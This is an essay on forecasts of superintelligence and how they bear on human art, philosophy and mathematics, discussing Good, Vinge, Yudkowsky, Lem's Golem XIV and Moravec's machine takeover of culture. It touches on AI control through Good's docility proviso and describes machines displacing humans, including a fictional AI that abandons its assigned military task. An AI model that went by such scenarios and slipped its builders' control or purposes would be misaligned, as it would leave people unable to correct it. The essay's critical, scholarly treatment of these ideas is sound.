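# Superintelligence and the future of human art, philosophy and mathematics: transhumanist and singularitarian visions and their critics

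## What the visions claim and what the critics object

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field of thought. Writers on machine intelligence have forecast such minds since the 1960s, and many expect human art, philosophy and mathematics to seem minor compared with what these minds produce, or to become unnecessary. Some critics believe the forecast and dread it, while others think it rests on a mistake about what artists, philosophers and mathematicians are doing.

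### The vocabulary

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, and he counted wisdom and social skills as well as creativity in science. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would have experiences, so a machine with no inner life could qualify. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and although they can do many things no individual can, they are worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. The exclusion matters because mathematics as a whole already exceeds what any one mathematician can grasp, yet nobody concludes that individual mathematicians are superfluous.

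The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested that a superintelligence would surpass the cleverest human by at least as much as the cleverest human surpasses a mouse. He admitted that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared across very different systems. For the sake of argument, he proposed measuring it by behaviour alone. That is reasonable for asking how machines will change the world, but it is more contestable in the arts, where some people would say that a poem about grief is a different achievement if its maker has never felt grief.

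In a set of questions and answers for the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) distinguished "weak superintelligence", a human-like mind running at, say, a thousand times human speed, from "strong superintelligence", a mind that is qualitatively smarter. He pointed out that speeding up a dog's brain would never produce a human intellect. But he doubted that the distinction is sharp, since a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation a machine can.

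"Singularity" is the least consistently used of the terms. It usually means the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change and human forecasts fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described it as the point where "our models must be discarded". Most accounts of how it would come about involve an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth that would follow if machines could design better machines, which would then design better ones still. Some writers use "singularity" for accelerating technology in general, and a few use it for a literal leap to infinite speed and intelligence.

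Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, complained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people confuse three schools of thought about the singularity. One expects technology to accelerate smoothly, which lets forecasters put dates on inventions. Another, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being that smart. The third expects a feedback loop of self-improvement. These views support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099, or describes the music of the far future in detail, assumes that the world after superintelligence is predictable, which Vinge's school denies.

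Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed the biological limits of human life and thought. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* contrasts it with older humanism, which relied on education and culture to improve people. Many transhumanists hope to become posthuman, meaning beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. According to Bostrom's questions and answers, posthumans could be wholly artificial minds, human minds copied into computers, or people who have accumulated many small enhancements. The word does not imply that ordinary humans have died out.

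Bostrom (2008) made the test more exact in a later essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A posthuman has at least one general capacity (for health, thought or emotion) that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. Someone who stayed vigorous for three centuries with an ordinary mind would therefore be posthuman but not superintelligent. The capacity for thought is the one relevant to art, philosophy and mathematics, and Bostrom included in it the ability to appreciate music and to understand mathematics.

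A singularitarian expects a singularity and thinks that people should bring it about or steer it well. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) required singularitarians to work for a singularity, not just believe that one was likely, and to want it for everyone. A person scheming to become the first superhuman mind and leave the rest of humanity behind would not count. Usage has loosened since, and LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records that some people now apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity.

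Bostrom listed singularitarianism as one current within transhumanism, and the two overlap heavily, but a person can hold either view without the other. A transhumanist who wants a longer life and a better memory might think superintelligent machines improbable or unwelcome, and a singularitarian might care mainly about building a well-behaved machine and not want to alter human bodies at all. Yudkowsky addressed some of his readers as people who had come to singularitarianism without first becoming transhumanists.

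### Superiority, redundancy and incomprehensibility

The forecasts contain at least three claims, which writers often fail to separate. The superiority claim is that machines will do art, philosophy and mathematics better than any human. The redundancy claim is that nobody will then need human work in these fields for any result. The incomprehensibility claim is that humans will be unable to understand what the machines produce. In his questions and answers, Bostrom moved from redundancy to superiority within two sentences, writing that superintelligence may be the last invention people ever need to make and that superintelligences would carry on further science and technology more effectively than humans. His description of posthuman life likewise moves directly from "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" to thoughts that unenhanced humans could not think.

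Suppose a machine writes better fugues (pieces in which several voices take up the same theme in turn) than any human, but finishes only one a year. Suppose also that any trained listener can follow them. The superiority claim would be true of this machine, but its music would not be incomprehensible. Human work would not be redundant either, because organists who wanted fifty new fugues in a year would still need people to write forty-nine of them.

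If the machine only equaled the best living composer but worked instantly and for free, nobody would need a human to compose a fugue. If it instead wrote in ninety voices, with two hundred notes to the octave, no human could follow the music by ear. That music might also be bad, and organists would still want fugues in four voices.

In the example of the ninety-voice machine, there is a tension between the claim that the music is better than Bach and the claim that no human can follow it. A listener who cannot follow the music is not well placed to judge whether it is better, so anyone who makes both claims needs to explain how people could find out.

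Incomprehensibility also differs from unpredictability, since a listener who cannot guess the next bar of a fugue may still understand it on hearing it. There is also more than one way to fail to understand something. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, compared our position with that of chimpanzees, who lack the mental equipment to grasp human philosophy or the complexities of human society. He had in mind limits like our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. He did not mean that posthuman ideas would be impossible to state in our language. The sphere is an awkward example for him, because mathematicians can understand a good deal about such spheres, and prove theorems about them, without visualising them.

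### What the critics object

One objection is that superintelligence would deprive people of meaning by making their work redundant. Much of the point of a working life comes from the thought of contributing something that would otherwise not exist. If machines can supply every theorem, argument and song that anyone wants, people can no longer contribute in this way, and they lose the meaning that came with it. The argument is weakest in its premise about where meaning comes from. Nobody needs an amateur choir, yet its members do not seem to find their rehearsals pointless. The worry also appears in singularitarian writing. *Singularity Fun Theory* discusses the anxiety that people with unlimited lives would need artificial danger to have any fun, or would have to rewire themselves to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs.

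Another objection is that humans would be unable to understand the future. People might live comfortably among results that they could use but not follow, and so no longer take part in an inquiry that their ancestors began. The argument is usually made by analogy. In a 1998 message to the Extropians email list, a transhumanist forum, Hal Finney argued that if posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, and insects understand nothing of human society, then we should expect to understand nothing of posthuman society. The conclusion depends on whether the comparison is right. Finney uses an insect, Bostrom a chimpanzee and Chalmers a mouse, which suggests that nobody has measured how large the gap in understanding would be.

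Closure and loss of meaning can occur separately. Superintelligent machines might write textbooks so clear that every student understood the new mathematics, yet leave professional mathematicians with nothing to discover. Or people might find plenty of meaning in gardens, friendships and choirs without understanding why the machines do what they do.

The remaining objection is that the forecasters misunderstand what art, philosophy and mathematics are. Critics say they picture three industries producing songs, doctrines and theorems, in which a better producer can replace a worse one. But if philosophy is partly a matter of working out one's own views, nobody can do it for someone else, just as nobody can exercise for someone else. Critics can make this argument and still accept that the machines will be brilliant. However, practitioners often do want the product. A mathematician who has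 spent ten years on a conjecture would like to know whether it is true. The critics therefore have to show that the product is a minor part of what people value in these activities, which may be easier to show for some activities than for others.

Much of the criticism of transhumanism is about changing people. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, described a camp of "bioconservatives", among them Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben, who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. The objections about meaning, closure and mistaken conception, however, would apply even if humans stayed exactly as they are and only the machines changed.

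### Value as a means and value for its own sake

Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. A bridge calculation has mostly instrumental value, while an evening spent playing string quartets with friends has final value if anything does. The redundancy claim directly concerns instrumental value. If a machine supplies the result, human effort is no longer a useful means of getting it, but that alone does not show whether the effort is worth making for its own sake.

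Final value and usefulness are not entirely separate. A scientist may prize research for its own sake partly because it adds to what humanity knows, so taking away that usefulness may also reduce the research's final value.

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) separated two contrasts that are easy to confuse: ends versus means, and intrinsic versus extrinsic goodness. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains intrinsic value as value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. On the traditional view, whatever is valuable for its own sake, or has final value, is valuable because of those properties. Several philosophers now hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

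Whether final value must be intrinsic affects how we value art made by machines. Two fugues could be identical note for note, one written by a machine and the other by a woman in memory of her father. If final value must be intrinsic, the two have the same amount of it. If it need not be, the history of the woman's fugue can make it worth caring about for its own sake in a way the machine's is not. A sceptic can answer that her fugue has only sentimental value, and that we are confusing our attachment to a person with the merit of a score.

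### Knowing that something is true and understanding why

People know most of what they know through testimony, which means someone else told them. Testimony from a reliable source is not an inferior way to learn facts, but understanding why something is true is a different achievement.

A student may learn from a teacher that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. She then knows the rule, but she can see why it holds if she draws a dot, borders it on two sides with three more to make a two-by-two square, then adds five more to make a three-by-three square, and so on. Each border needs two more dots than the last, so adding the odd numbers in order always makes a square. She can then work out that the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*² + *n*, because each is one more than the matching odd number, whereas a student who had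 only the teacher's word would have to ask.

A machine could greatly widen the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. In a formal proof, a person or machine writes out every step in a computer language, such as Lean, so that a program can check it. Someone who runs the checker and gets a pass has excellent grounds for believing the theorem but may have no idea why it holds. Humanity as a whole could come to accept theorems from machines as the student accepts them from her teacher.

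How much this matters depends on the subject. An engineer can use a theorem on trust. It is much odder to adopt a view about free will because a reliable source says it is true, and odder still to call a painting beautiful when one has only been told that it is.

### Why the three fields may fare differently

Mathematical proofs can be checked publicly, and finding a proof may take a far better mind than checking one. People or simple programs can therefore confirm the work of a machine that no human could rival, so its superiority could become clear even to people who didn't understand its work. Correctness also has a ceiling, because nobody can make a correct proof more correct. A LessWrong page on superhuman performance gives a similar example: a superintelligence could not beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, because humans can play the game perfectly. A better mind can only prove more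 things, or find shorter or clearer proofs. Checking a proof doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving.

Philosophers have no agreed check of this kind. They can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they mostly disagree about the premises. Bostrom suggested that philosophy may lack settled answers because we are not smart enough to find them. If he is right, a superintelligence might find them, but its human readers would still have to tell true answers from merely persuasive ones. A rival explanation is that some of these questions depend on what people care about, or on how they choose to weigh competing considerations. In that case, more intelligence would produce better arguments on every side without ending the dispute.

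Art depends on an audience, so anyone who calls future art "better" has to say for whom. Bostrom's posthuman listener has acquired new sensibilities along with the new music. A listener without them would not hear that music as greater than Mozart's. A machine composing for humans, by contrast, has to write music they can take in, so it competes directly with human composers. Whether it displaces them depends partly on whether audiences want only the sounds or also want to know that a person made them, which is the same question as in the example of the two identical fugues.

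## 1958 to 1996: Machines that do all intellectual work, and a future people cannot understand

The claim that machines would surpass people began as a prediction that they would catch up. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made ten-year predictions for computers in four fields, including mathematics and music. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, read the text at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and the two were building some of the first artificial intelligence programs.

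### Four predictions with a deadline

The people at the banquet mostly worked on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints extracts from the talk, in which Simon argued that most practical problems are not well structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search by trial and error. Simon believed computers could now use heuristics too.

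He admitted he had few examples. The best documented was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to look for proofs in elementary logic. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's treatise, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that the programmers wrote with the Logic Theorist as co-author. Simon also mentioned the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music in what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint. A judge he trusted had told him the result was aesthetically interesting.

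On this basis he predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most psychological theories would be computer programs, or else qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

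Later accounts often misreport the list. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection that moves the chess prediction to a 1956 presidential address. Some versions cut the fourth prediction off at "qualitative statements", which would have made it nearly worthless, since plenty of psychology already consisted of those. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes it in full.

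The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years after the deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, though the official title was not at stake. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) offers the Robbins problem, an algebraic question from the 1930s, as the best available candidate for the predicted theorem. A program at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. But Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, and this question came from Herbert Robbins, not the program. By 2026 AI systems were proving clearly important theorems, so at least the proving half of the prediction has come true.

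Sullivan offered no match for the music prediction, which is hard to date because its only test was the opinion of critics. The prediction about psychology came true slowly and only in part. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, was still not running any simulations of thought in 1969. In the mid-1960s its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted that thinking is a kind of computation only after they had personal computers. Even that is a looser idea than Simon's prediction that most theories in psychology would be programs or statements about programs.

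Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counted one in four of the predictions as a success. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*), however, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. His verdict is fair on the direction of change but odd given that every prediction was for "within ten years".

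The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the talk at once. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. More seriously, he objected that it was irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining those words. Simon and Newell replied, in a letter also titled *Letter to the Editor* (1958), that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply the words to human behaviour. On this view, a program that does what a composer does is composing. Someone who thinks that composing also requires having something to express will reject this view, and the ILLIAC's counterpoint could not have settled the disagreement.

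Simon told the banquet that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He did not say that machines would go far beyond people or that people would be unable to follow them. He wanted to find out how experts solve problems and teach computers to do the same, and a machine that reasons with human rules of thumb should be fairly easy for humans to understand. Deep Blue won without imitating human thought. One of its programmers, Joe Hoane, said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". The chess prediction therefore came true in a way that removed one reason to expect powerful machines to be intelligible.

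### Good's argument and the last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, dropped the assumption that machines would stop at the human level. Good (1959) began a lecture by saying that for over two thousand years people had devised tools to aid or partly replace thought, and that most of the inventors were philosophers. His examples ran from Aristotle's logic to Babbage's unfinished calculating machine. Good (1962) imagined handing the hardest scientific problems to machines, after which medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next and "human scientists might have to take a back seat".

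The argument that made him famous is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, and flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the note in which he dated the final version to May 1964. It takes up only a few sentences of a long paper, most of which is about how the brain might store meanings. Set out in steps, it runs:

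1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

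The third step needs a further assumption, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. Suppose people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it was the best they could build. Because it is a better designer than they are, it could then design a machine better than itself, which gives one round of improvement.

An intelligence explosion needs many rounds of redesign, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. If the first machine has an ability of 1 on some scale, and each machine can design a successor 50 per cent more able than itself, the tenth successor has an ability of about 58. But if the first redesign adds a half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, no machine ever reaches 2. Good gave no reason for expecting the first pattern, and in 2026 the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman still doubted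 that self-improvement would go as forecast. The second pattern would fall short of an explosion, but people would still have a machine that far surpassed them, because the first machine is far ahead of them by definition.

People who quote Good often leave out his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it, whereas Vinge kept it. The proviso affects more than safety, because a machine can tell us how to control it only if we can understand what it tells us. Good's last invention therefore depends on superior minds being able to explain at least one very difficult thing to inferior ones.

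He was less confident about how the machines would work. He expected people to build the first one out of artificial neural circuitry and machines to build the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century and transform society "in an unimaginable way". This is an early form of the claim that people cannot understand the future, but he made it in passing, without an argument and apparently without much worry.

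### What "all the intellectual activities" assumes

Good's definition covers writing a sonnet and arguing about free will as well as designing a computer, assuming that these are intellectual activities. The explosion, however, depends only on the designing. Steps 2 to 4 would still follow if the definition left out art and philosophy, so the argument does not show that machines will surpass people in either. Good made surpassing people in these fields part of the definition, and anyone who doubts that it will happen can reply that no machine will ever meet the definition, however good machines become at engineering.

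A defender of Good's argument could fill the gap by adding the premise that a machine able to redesign itself could make itself a better poet or philosopher. But the machine would need some way to recognise improvement. An engineer can compare two computers by timing them on the same task, but there is no similar test for comparing two accounts of free will. And if part of an elegy's merit lies in who wrote it and for whom, no redesign of the machine can supply that part. The premise may still be true for much of what people want from art and philosophy, such as memorable lines and valid arguments, but it needs a separate defence for each activity.

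Good's claim is also limited to inventions. People need an invention for what it does, so one good vaccine makes a second one for the same disease less urgent. Nobody needed *Middlemarch* in that sense, and having it did not reduce the need for other novels. Even if Good was right about the last invention, he gave no reason to expect an end to new novels.

Good wrote that "perhaps there is nothing more important than metaphysics", but that building an artificial intelligence would still require representing meaning in some physical form. He also granted that people had the advantage in imagination, at least over the machines of his day. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, reported in *Fortune* the fear that creative computers would leave most people in a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role".

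### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge turned Good's claim about what machines would be able to do into one about what people would be able to know, and he came to it through fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to the human level. When he tried to sell a story about a human raised to superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it. Ramshackle Vampire (2012) quotes the rejection: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be able to think a superhuman mind's thoughts in order to write them.

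Vinge extended the point from one character to the whole future. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then pass through a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought this already affected novelists, who could set a realistic story more than a century ahead only if they put a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that writers faced "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future.

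Vinge never numbered his premises, but he seems to reason that forecasting a society requires a model of whoever is driving change in it. Until now people have driven that change, and we can model people because we are people. After the singularity, more intelligent minds would drive it, and by Vinge's principle we cannot predict them. Our models would therefore fail, especially for whatever depends most on new ideas.

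Vinge meant his comparison with animals to show how large the failure would be. Animals adapt, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. The difference described here is one of speed, which is a weak basis for saying that we could not understand the results. His argument was better later in the essay, where he described "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in kind, although he conceded that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

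Vinge acknowledged an earlier version of the singularity. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This idea is weaker than Vinge's in two respects. It requires only faster and faster change in the way people live, without any mind above the human level. It also does not imply that nobody could understand what came next. A medieval guildsman who moved to an industrial city could have learned how a factory worked, even though his guild could not have continued there. Vinge, however, read von Neumann as saying that the future would be unknowable. He told an interviewer in 2001 that their ideas differed in the cause, which for him was the creation of something smarter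 than human.

Vinge was not consistent about how much people can know of the future beyond the singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview held by Elon University, he called things beyond it "completely unknowable". In his talk for Accelerating Change 2005, Vinge (2005) said only that they are "less knowable/predictable than before". His 1993 essay describes that future in some detail. He predicted that superhuman minds will communicate at variable bandwidths, many of them far above speech, and that parts of a self will be copied and merged. He thought a mind that wants to live for ever will have to keep growing, because one that stayed the same size would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He also argued that our categories of good and evil will no longer fit, since they presuppose isolated minds that do not change. If Vinge could reach such substantial philosophical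 claims with an ordinary brain, the philosophy of the new era is not wholly closed to us.

He also held that people could pass through the wall by enhancing themselves, and might then "understand the deepest mysteries". His claim that the future would be incomprehensible applied to people who did not enhance themselves.

Novelists found ways around Campbell's objection. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to SF Encyclopedia, the characters skip the singularity in suspended animation and emerge after it. Other books describe the change through people it has passed by. Novelists who use these devices accept Campbell's point that they cannot portray a superhuman mind from the inside, but they can still say a great deal from the outside.

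### Yudkowsky in 1996

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), and he later disowned much of what he had written in those years. The essay is still the boldest statement of the view that hard problems become easy with enough intelligence. It begins by supposing that each doubling of computing speed takes researchers two years of work. If the researchers are machines of human ability, running on the computers they improve, the first doubling still takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the speed would have passed every finite limit.

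Vinge noted in a 2005 talk that a singularity does not require an infinity. The sum counts only the time spent thinking. If manufacturing a chip for each doubling also takes a month, the time per doubling can never fall below a month. Speed would still grow more than four-thousandfold a year at that rate, so this objection rules out the infinity but leaves most of the reason for alarm.

The essay's central thesis is that problems are hard only relative to a mind's level of intelligence. A slight increase in intelligence would make some impossible problems obvious, and a large enough increase would make all of them obvious. If that is right, philosophical questions remain unsolved because of the limits of philosophers' intelligence.

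Taken literally, the thesis is false. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and this limit applies to any computer, however intelligent. Other questions can't be answered because the evidence is missing. No amount of intelligence will recover the tune a shepherd whistled one morning in 900 BC if no trace of it survives. The thesis has to be limited to problems that some possible mind could solve, and philosophers disagree about whether the disputed questions of philosophy are among them.

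Another difficulty is that better concepts and a teacher can turn an impossible problem into an obvious one without any increase in intelligence. Ordinary school pupils are no cleverer than the best geometers of antiquity, but they can find areas that would have taxed those geometers because they have learned algebra and calculus, which other people worked out and wrote down. This supports the case for superintelligence as a source of solutions, since a superior mind might find such concepts quickly. But because people have been good at passing concepts on, it also counts against the inference that we could not follow those solutions.

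### Golem XIV

By then the Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem had written something close to the story that Campbell thought impossible. nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* dates *Golem XIV* to 1973, when it appeared in the collection known in English as *Imaginary Magnitude*. Lem extended it into a short book in 1981. It is presented as a computer's lectures, with a foreword and an afterword by scholars who knew the computer.

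The American military builds Golem to plan strategy, but the machine loses interest in strategy and takes up philosophy. It ends up lecturing to invited scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its first lecture is an unflattering account of human beings. Golem argues that evolution is a process by which a genetic code copies itself, and that organisms are only its means of transmission. It says that human intelligence arose as a by-product, and that people have since built self-flattering philosophies around the accident. It predicts that they will eventually have to choose between keeping their nature and keeping up with reason.

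In a later lecture Golem discusses itself. It says that minds improve in separate levels rather than smoothly, with zones of silence between the levels, and that a mind that crosses a zone can no longer talk to those on the other side. Another machine in the book, Honest Annie, has already stopped dealing with people. Golem then falls silent too, and the scholars can only guess why.

Lem's picture is fuller than Good's or Vinge's because it separates two stages. At first, people can follow the superior machine's philosophy, argue with it and take offence. They lose the ability to understand it only after it becomes more intelligent still. But Lem faced Campbell's difficulty too. He had to write every sentence Golem speaks, so the part of its thought that exceeds ours appears in the book only as silence. Golem may be silent because it has nothing more to say that people could grasp, or because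 it has broken down or lost interest in them. People could not tell these apart from outside, so a machine that stopped explaining itself would not have shown that its thoughts were beyond us.

### From "smarter" to "unintelligible"

Campbell's remark is convincing about producing superhuman thoughts, because a novelist who could write down a superhuman's solution to a problem would have solved it. Following a solution is usually much easier. The story goes that the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, told to add the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that they form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101, which gives 5,050. Few children would think of that, but most can follow it in a minute. Vinge's argument about forecasting requires only that people cannot produce a superhuman's solutions, while the claim that the future would be incomprehensible also requires that they cannot follow them.

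The animal comparison is meant to cover both, since a chimpanzee can neither discover calculus nor learn it. Vinge did not say whether it fails because it has no language in which anyone could explain calculus or because it cannot hold enough in mind at once. If the reason is language, humans are not in the chimpanzee's position, because we have one. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that any mind able to form explanations can in principle understand any explanation. If the reason is how much the chimpanzee can hold in mind, the comparison is more worrying, because our capacity is limited too.

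Length may be a more serious obstacle than depth. Suppose a machine settles a question in ethics with an argument of a million lines, each as plain as a step in a school textbook. A philosopher who read one line a minute for eight hours every day would need nearly six years to finish. An argument of a billion lines would take about 5,700 years, so nobody could take in the whole even if every line were easy to follow. A machine could produce such arguments merely by being fast. Vinge imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than its masters, which would have 57 years to think in half an hour of their time.

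Whether we could understand a superior mind's conclusions would then depend on how far it could shorten the explanation without losing the point. Mathematicians and philosophers often do this with long arguments, and a superior mind should be better at it. It would also have to be willing to try, which depends on how people build it, an issue Good had already raised in his proviso about docility. So a smarter mind's conclusions would not necessarily be unintelligible to us. Some results may still have no short explanation, and nobody knows how many of the interesting ones are like that.

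### Whether intelligence has a single scale

All these forecasts describe minds as above or below ours. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to this ranking in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, in proportions that differ between minds, rather than a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it has buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. On this view, evolution did not produce a ladder with humans near the top, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and people should expect many kinds of machine mind, each better than us at some things and worse at others.

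Singularitarians can reply that they never needed a single scale. Good's machine by definition surpasses us in *all* intellectual activities, and Bostrom's in practically every field. A runner who beats another at every distance from the sprint to the marathon is the better runner, however the distances are weighted. Similarly, a machine that was ahead on every one of Kelly's dimensions would be smarter on any reasonable way of combining them. Chalmers made the argument for an explosion independent of the word "intelligence". The argument requires some capacity that helps in building systems with more of that capacity, and the explosion matters to us if other abilities we care about tend to increase with that capacity.

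Kelly could answer that no machine will be ahead on every dimension, because getting better at one means getting worse at another. That may hold for a brain of fixed size, but it is less persuasive for machines, whose builders can add hardware or combine several specialised systems. The strong form of the objection therefore seems to fail against the superiority claim. The objection does show that the claim has to be established field by field, and that a machine's success at chess is poor evidence of how well it writes elegies.

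Works within a single art also differ along many dimensions. No piece of music can be both the most austere and the most lavish, so it makes little sense to forecast a best possible piece. But one composer can write both kinds, so a machine might surpass every human composer in every style even if none of its pieces was the best overall.

Yudkowsky later suggested measuring intelligence by results, as the ability to bring about a chosen outcome across many different domains with limited resources. This avoids ranking mental faculties, but somebody has to choose the outcome first. In chess the outcome is checkmate, whereas philosophers disagree about what would count as success in philosophy. They cannot learn which outcome to aim for from a more powerful method of reaching one.

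Kelly's objection is more damaging to the incomprehensibility claim. The series from insect or mouse to human to posthuman is persuasive only if minds can be ranked on a single scale and a wide enough gap on it prevents understanding. Superiority on every dimension does not establish this, because people can understand what an ability produces even when they are far behind in it. An accountant, for example, understands the answers of a pocket calculator that does arithmetic better than any mathematician ever has.

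## 1988 to 2005: Human culture inherited by machines or merged with them

Vinge thought that nobody could foresee what would happen after superhuman minds arrived, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed he could see far beyond that point. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would take over human culture much as grown children take over a family business, and that the human race would retire and eventually fade out.

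### From genes to machines

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) summarised the book's argument. For most of the history of life, only genes carried useful information from one generation to the next. Then some animals evolved nervous systems that could learn, and a few of them could teach others by example and later in language. People now keep much of what they know outside their bodies, in libraries and computers, but they still have to read the books and repair the computers. Moravec expected that to end once machines learned to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* reprints, he wrote that culture would then pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery".

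Moravec (1989), in *Human Culture*, called this a "genetic takeover". According to *Memetic Takeover*, the phrase comes from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first organisms carried their heredity in clay crystals, and that DNA developed alongside the clay and later replaced it. In Moravec's version, people correspond to the clay and machines to the DNA.

Moravec treated culture as information, which a machine can store at least as well as a person. This view fits mathematics, since a proof is the same on paper or on a disk. It fits a lullaby less well, because much of what parents hand down is the practice of singing it to a child.

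Moravec dated the takeover by estimating how much computing a brain does. The retina has about a million output fibres, each carrying some ten results a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to reproduce each result, which makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second. A desk computer of the time was about a million times too slow. Since the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a personal computer to reach that speed in forty years, or around 2028.

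The date isn't very sensitive to the multiplier, since using 1,000 or 100,000 instead would have moved it by less than seven years. But the estimate covers only hardware, and Moravec was vague about where the software would come from. In the interview *Hans Moravec* (1998), the questioner pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and still were. Elon University records his 1995 forecast that by 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots.

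### Human minds in an economy of computation

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) looked much further ahead, to a time when machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Programs that do mathematics, engineering or art live there beside human minds copied into computers. All of them sell their work to pay for memory and computing time, and those that earn too little shrink, merge with others or disappear. Artists can make a living if some customers happen to like their work.

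His argument that humans would lose out in this network has roughly four steps:

1. Every mind has to earn the memory and computing time it uses.
2. A human mind costs more to run than an artificial mind of equal ability, and works more clumsily.
3. So artificial minds will outbid human ones.
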